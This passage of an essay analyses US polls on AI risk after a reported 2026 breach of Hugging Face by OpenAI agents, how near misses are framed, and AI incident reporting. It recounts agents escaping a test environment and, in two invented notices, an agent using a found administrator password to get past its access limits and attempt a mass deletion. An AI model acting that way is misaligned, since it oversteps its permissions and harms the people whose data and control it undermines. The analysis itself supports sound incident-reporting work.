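| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity: 17%. Significant risk: 20%. Moderate risk: 26% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults, online | AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm: 73% |
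| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Adults nationwide | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival: 73% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | Adults on an Ipsos panel | High risk of AI hacking secure systems: 73%. Of many lost jobs: 65%. Of human extinction: 33% |

In the ABC poll, more people rated hacking a high risk than rated job losses or extinction a high risk. Hacking is the danger that the breaches made visible, so this fits the idea that they frightened people about hacking in particular. But nobody seems to have published earlier results for the same question, and people had reasons to fear hackers long before AI agents existed.

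In the Quinnipiac poll, by contrast, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and only 33 percent about autonomous AI agents. The agents that breached Hugging Face had not been instructed to attack the company, so the breach better illustrates the less common fear. But someone who blamed OpenAI's engineers could see it as another example of people misusing AI.

Wording strongly affects the results of polls about extinction. When asked about the level of risk, 33 percent of the public say it is high, but 73 percent say they are at least somewhat concerned. Before the breaches, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The six-point difference between that result and the ABC figure of 33 percent may not reflect a rise in concern,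 because "likely" is a stronger claim than "high risk" and registered voters differ from adults in general.

A longer comparison suggests a rise. In April 2023, 46 percent of people YouGov polled were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 73 percent in Quinnipiac's question about human survival. Some of the gap probably comes from the different wording and from comparing an online panel with telephone interviews. Any real rise happened over the more than three years between the polls, and they can't show that it came in the summer of 2026.

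Worry can also grow without changing what people want done. By September, many people wanted precautions. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be bad. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But much of this support came before the breaches. In March, 74 percent told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier.

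### Other reasons for concern

Americans had been growing more worried about AI for years. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report Pew surveys in which the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023. The share has barely moved since, and was 52 percent when Pew interviewed 3,488 people in late June 2026, less than a month before the Hugging Face announcement. Among adults under 30, it rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026. Concern also rose 11 points on Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life between April 2025 and March 2026. Any rise after July therefore has to be compared with these earlier trends.

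Worry about jobs is the most obvious rival explanation. Between 2024 and June 2026, the share of adults who told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs rose from 64 to 71 percent. Quinnipiac found a larger increase, from 56 to 70 percent in the year to March 2026. CBS News notes that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways too. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, while the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 73 to 79 percent. Gallup did not report whether the 2026 interviews came before or after July. The 39 percent is also almost the same as the 40 percent Gallup found in 2023, so concern on this measure had fallen and then returned.

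Data centres have made AI unpopular for reasons unrelated to safety. In March, Americans opposed a new one in their own community by 65 to 24 percent. Among opponents, 72 percent mentioned electricity costs and 64 percent mentioned water. In October, about two thirds opposed building more data centres nationwide. Someone who dislikes the noise and the bills could easily tell a pollster that AI is bad for society without having heard of the Hugging Face breach.

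There was also a lot of other alarming news in September. A researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10 percent within a decade. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and his counterparts at OpenAI and xAI agreed. Politico's interviewers started work the next day. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In its report on the Politico poll, Blaze News attributes the public's fears to these warnings and doesn't mention the breaches.

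However, the breaches may have prompted the warnings by alarming people inside the companies, who then alarmed everyone else, as the theory of social amplification would suggest. If so, a study that controlled for the executives' warnings would understate the effect of the breaches. But researchers at Anthropic had feared extinction long before July, and some of them might have spoken out anyway.

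The gap in concern between the parties seems to have changed little. In March, 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about AI. In September, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The questions differ, but the gap was already wide before the breaches and before President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax". YouGov conducted its poll from 18 to 21 September, so we can't separate the effect of the breaches on the rise in concern from the effects of the resignation and the executives' statements.

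### Whether concern has lasted

Research on failed terrorist attacks suggests that alarm about the breaches should have faded within months unless something similar happened again. Similar events did follow, with new disclosures and pauses in nearly every month until the end of September, and the October polls still found widespread concern. AP-NORC's figure on the pace of development matched Pew's from February, and ABC's poll, three months after OpenAI's admission, found that 57 percent thought AI was bad for society.

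There is little evidence from later in the year. WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (December 2026) describes a survey of voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey after the November midterm elections. More than seven in ten were concerned about misleading political content made with AI, but this doesn't show how they felt about agents that break out of tests. No national pollster seems to have repeated any of the September questions in November or December, so it is unclear whether concern about AI agents has lasted.

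Individual reactions could outlast the headlines. In December The Atlanta Journal-Constitution published an essay by Sameh Abdelaziz, a retired engineer who had spent his career in airline technology. He wrote that in his day a test environment was isolated and a program could reach only what someone had given it. The breach convinced him that he could no longer rely on such assumptions, though not that AI was about to take over the world. He then turned to jobs and retraining, which he thought governments should deal with now. One essay isn't evidence of public opinion, but it shows how a person can take a breach seriously and still rank other dangers above it.

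Voters seem to give AI low priority even when they consider it dangerous. Before the breaches, Jain found that only 6 percent of registered voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, even though 27 percent thought it was likely to cause extinction. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on 29 September, 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. But people can prefer those candidates and still vote on the cost of living, so the poll doesn't show that AI had become a priority.

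### The missing comparison

No published panel study or experiment seems to isolate the effect of the breaches. A panel study questions the same people more than once, which removes chance differences between samples. Pew's June survey drew on a standing panel, so Pew could question the same 3,488 people again to find out who had become more concerned. It would also need to ask whether they had heard of the breaches. Even then, people who follow AI news might have become more worried for other reasons.

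Another method is to take a survey that was already under way when news broke and compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after. The two groups should be similar, apart from what they have heard. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) nearly had the data for such a comparison. It questioned 1,320 Americans about AI between 16 June and 19 July, ending two days before OpenAI's admission. If half the interviews had come after the admission, a comparison could have detected a change of about eight points. The survey is still a good baseline, because the centre had asked some of the same questions in February and March and could ask them again.

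YouGov's polls were better timed. It interviewed 1,559 adult citizens between 25 and 27 July for a poll that included AI (YouGov, 2026), and had also polled on AI in May. Any matching questions in the two polls would allow a before-and-after comparison over a shorter period than any other national survey described here, and the September news could not have affected the July answers. The comparison would still measure only the first shock, when most people knew little more than that an AI system had escaped and been caught.

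## How can an averted failure be presented as a sign of danger, and at what cost?

OpenAI called its breach of Hugging Face a warning shot, but it could have described the same events as an intrusion that Hugging Face detected and stopped. The polls can't show whether the choice of words affected anyone. Researchers have tested the effects of such wording about hurricanes, terrorist attacks and space missions. Their results suggest that keeping a near miss from reassuring people is easier than making it alarm them.

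### Messages that researchers have tested

When Tinsley and colleagues told people how close an earlier escape had come to disaster, these people's precautions returned to about the level of those who had heard of no escape. Dillon and Tinsley later tested, in the second experiment of their 2015 paper, whether messages about the hazard's risk could also offset the effect of a near miss.

People judge the same facts about a disaster's probability and cost differently depending on their own near misses, although officials often assume that everyone will respond in the same way. Dillon therefore advises against relying on these facts. She suggests that people whose last near miss did no damage may also need information about the harm it could have caused.

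Frightening information can also fail to persuade people. News4Jax's *Why do people ignore even dire warnings about hurricanes* (2018) describes a survey in which Rebecca Morss, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, gave 1,716 people a hypothetical hurricane and tested messages about its hazards, its effects on society, and its dangers in deliberately frightening terms. A warning that people would probably die swayed very few, though some may already have intended to leave. The survey tested warnings in general, not messages correcting the impression left by a near miss.

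Inside an organisation, the aim is to get staff to notice that a success was partly luck. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, report three studies of MBA students and of NASA managers and contractors. Subtle prompts that encouraged risk aversion and a sense of accountability and of the project's importance led people to examine near misses more critically.

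Dillon, Tinsley, Peter Madsen and Edward Rogers then studied NASA's anomaly reports from unmanned missions in *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*. The reports covered 1989 to 2010, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). NASA staff reported more near misses when leaders emphasized safety more relative to goals such as efficiency, and when more was at stake in the project. Each factor had an effect alone, and the two also interacted.

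More reports could just mean that more went wrong. Follow-up laboratory experiments help to address this, because there too an emphasis on safety and high stakes each made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success. These findings don't show that the messages prevented accidents. Accountability can also backfire. In flight simulator experiments, novice pilots who had to answer to supervisors for their performance were less likely to think about what they could have done differently after a close call, and they learned less from it.

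Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, suggests two ways to get people to take a near miss as a warning. The first is to convince them, if it is true, that such near misses lead to accidents at a known and fairly high rate. The second is to stress how lucky they were and say less about how well they coped. He still thinks that using near misses to warn people is likely to backfire.

The first piece of advice lets an audience estimate how often to expect an accident. If one near miss in 50 ends in an accident, a factory with ten near misses a year should expect an accident about every five years, and one with 30 should expect one about every 20 months. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI agents, so anyone describing an AI failure has to rely mostly on the second piece of advice, which is easier to abuse.

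### Two notices about one failure

The two notices below describe the same incident at a fictional software company, whose AI agent removes duplicate records for customers day and night. Italics mark the sentences that most change how readers interpret the incident.

The first notice stresses that the controls worked:

> On the night of 3 March, an AI agent that tidies customers' records tried to delete 212,000 appointments belonging to 40 clinics. *Our systems blocked the deletion, and the clinics lost nothing.* An engineer shut the agent down within 20 minutes. We also keep a daily copy of all appointments. *Our safeguards worked.* We have since tightened the agent's access and improved our alerts.

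The second stresses what failed:

> On the night of 3 March, an AI agent that tidies customers' records tried to delete 212,000 appointments belonging to 40 clinics. It had found an administrator's password and used it to get past the limits on its access. *A monitoring program sent an alert to a mailbox that nobody was reading.* *The deletion failed only because a backup, which runs for one hour each night, had locked the database.* *At any other hour, the clinics would have lost their appointments.* An engineer who happened to be checking the backup saw the failed command and shut the agent down.

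Every factual statement in the first notice is defensible. The backup is one of the company's systems and did block the deletion, but most readers will imagine a safeguard built for that purpose. If the agent was equally likely to send the command at any hour, the backup had about a 4 percent chance of blocking it. A reader of the first notice would expect the next attempt to fail too, but it would probably succeed unless the company had made repairs.

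The second notice is more accurate about luck but exaggerates the harm. If staff could have restored the appointments from the daily copy in about six hours, losing only the changes made since then, 40 clinics would have had a bad day, which is much less harmful than the permanent loss the notice implies. The notice also leaves out the repairs.

| What an accurate notice must contain | First notice | Second notice |
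|---|---|---|
| What the agent tried to do, and the actual harm | Included | Included |
| How it got past the limits on its access | Missing | Included |
| The alert that nobody read | Missing | Included |
| What stopped the deletion, and whether it would do so again | Only "our systems" | Included |
| How bad the loss would have been | Mentions the copy but not the delay or the lost changes | Overstated |
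| What the company has repaired | Included in general terms | Missing |
| What the company still doesn't know, such as why the agent used the password | Missing | Missing |

*False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on hazard warnings, recommends that every warning include information about uncertainty, and that officials explain to the public why near misses and false alarms happened.

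Including all the facts may not be enough, since people in CREATE's research largely discounted the role of luck in a failed attack. Putting the sentence about the backup near the top would make sense, though nobody seems to have tested this with an AI incident.

### How an alarming account can mislead

The easiest way to exaggerate a near miss is to say that only one thing stood between people and disaster. That is true whenever only the last defence holds, whether it is a power station's last emergency generator, which might start 999 times out of 1,000, or the backup in the invented notice, which would stop about one deletion in 24. An accurate account therefore also has to say how reliable the last defence was.

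Framing a near miss as a sign of vulnerability misleads people if the defences worked as designed. Suppose the invented company's engineers had built the database to refuse mass deletions at any hour. Customers who read that luck had saved them might demand that the company replace the one part that had worked, while the unread mailbox went unfixed. The popular story of Stanislav Petrov is similarly misleading if Miles is right that Petrov's superiors also judged the alarm false.

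A story about luck can also make people fatalistic. If the clinics' appointments survived because of when a backup ran, a manager might conclude that preparing for such failures is pointless. In the CREATE project, news of an attack, presented on its own, left people feeling less able to cope, which is some evidence for this worry. A notice can reduce the problem by suggesting a useful precaution, such as printing the next day's appointments each evening.

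Alarming people may also help only briefly, since reactions faded in *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events*. A writer who presents a near miss as a sign of vulnerability to encourage precautions should therefore ask for them immediately.

### GPT-2 and the warning that people mocked

A vulnerable framing can also make people less likely to believe later warnings. Sceptics about AI often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. OpenAI announced this language model, which could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose, in February 2019. It withheld the full version because people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam, but it released a much smaller version at once and larger ones in May and August.

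Headlines called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, though OpenAI's announcement had not used those words. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity, and others joked that their own trivial programs were too dangerous to share. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Much more capable models are now in everyday use, and people still bring up GPT-2 when a company calls a new model dangerous.

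OpenAI's defenders can reply that this is outcome bias. The company couldn't know in February how people would use the model, and it described its decision as an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. The delay held up other researchers for about nine months, but nobody could have recalled the model once it was public. Suppose there was a one-in-twenty chance of misuse 100 times as harmful as the delay, and that waiting would have prevented it. On average, waiting would have prevented five times as much harm as it caused, but it would have looked foolish 19 times out of 20.

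The reply is right about the February decision but weaker as a defence of every later stage. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from models of different sizes. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the version OpenAI had already released in August scored 6.72. Withholding the full model after August therefore probably prevented little.

OpenAI also gave no probability of serious misuse, so nobody could later check whether its warning had been reasonable. A company that says there is a one-in-twenty chance of harm isn't proved wrong if no harm follows. In the road-salting experiment described earlier, stating the probability of frost helped people more than a small reduction in false alarms did.

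GPT-2 wasn't a near miss, because no disaster almost happened. Nobody seems to have measured whether the episode made people doubt later warnings. The cry-wolf effect appeared more with frequent tornado warnings than with rare hurricane evacuations, so AI companies that issue a warning with every new model may be more at risk of it than companies that warn rarely.

### The case for reassuring people

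A company often decides whether the public hears about a harmless failure. If customers and journalists treat every notice as proof of recklessness, other companies have a reason to keep quiet about their own failures. Crediting a company for detecting and stopping a failure rewards both monitoring and disclosure.

Reassurance can also prevent needless fear. The researchers who documented the near-miss effect have also worked on this problem. Dillon-Merrill, Shiffman and Tinsley set out to advise officials on how to communicate about events, especially near misses, without causing disproportionate fear and dread. Fear can lead people to take worse precautions. For example, a clinic that went back to paper records in response to the invented notice might lose more appointments than the agent would ever have deleted.

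Few people saw the Y2K repairs, which is another reason to credit the defences. An account of what engineers repaired, and what would have failed otherwise, shows people both that there was a danger and that the work was useful.

These arguments are strongest when the defences worked. When luck was the main reason disaster was averted, companies have their own reasons to prefer to see the event as a sign of resilience, and people tend to see it that way without encouragement. Regulators could protect companies that disclose failures and still insist on a frank account of what failed, as aviation has done for decades.

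### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding a similar instruction. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Partly because of that crash, the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that regulated them.

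NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before they add reports to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Drone operators can now file reports too. NASA's *UAS Safety Reporting* describes the reporting system to them as confidential, voluntary and nonpunitive. Alexander's *NASA’s ASRS an Effective Tool for Improving Unmanned Aviation Safety* encourages them to report close calls and unintentional rule violations.

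Other organisations have tried to copy this approach. *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), by the American research organisation CNA, recommends anonymity, freedom from blame and short forms, and cautions that the necessary trust may take years to develop. CNA calls its recommendations "promising practices" because it had not tested them against data.

A blame-free reporting form does not ensure that people report every kind of near miss. In *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, Jung and colleagues (2021) found that radiation oncology staff did not process and report all near misses equally. They noted that a near miss contains signs of both failure and success.

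Voluntary reports also can't measure how often near misses happen, because people report only what they notice and choose to write down. The Army's helicopter pilots over the Potomac, for example, could not report near misses they didn't know about.

### What AI rules and databases count

The main legal definitions of AI incidents mostly cover failures that have already done harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, the deception clause described earlier, covers some near misses.

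It is unclear whether that clause would cover the Hugging Face breach. That would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and on whether a hacking test counts as an evaluation designed to elicit deception. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish anonymised summaries.

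The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The invented company's failed deletion would not meet that definition or California's.

Public databases are broader. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts events that caused harm or nearly did. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses news reports to track AI incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm.

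Neither database can supply the ratio that Sandman's first piece of advice requires, because companies can keep harmless failures private more easily than harmful ones. Suppose the public learns of one AI near miss in 100 but one AI accident in two. A database with ten near misses and five accidents would show two near misses per accident when the true ratio was 100, making each near miss look 50 times as alarming as it should.

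The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed a scale for events in which people lose control of an AI system. IST's *Q&A* (2026) describes five levels, based on how incidents develop from controlled research settings to everyday use to widespread problems. At level 3, several warning signs may appear together, but people can still intervene and correct the course. At level 4, they may start to lose that ability, and the system may be concealing what it does. One of the scale's designers says in the *Q&A* that people often dismiss odd behaviour in everyday use as "glitches".

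A scale like this could help with the problem that GPT-2 illustrates, because officials could publicise a level 2 event without implying that catastrophe was near. But someone still has to decide the level, and the company whose system failed will usually have the best evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can score harmless events because power stations must report them and its staff have detailed models of each plant, but no AI regulator yet has both mandatory reports and detailed models of the systems it oversees.
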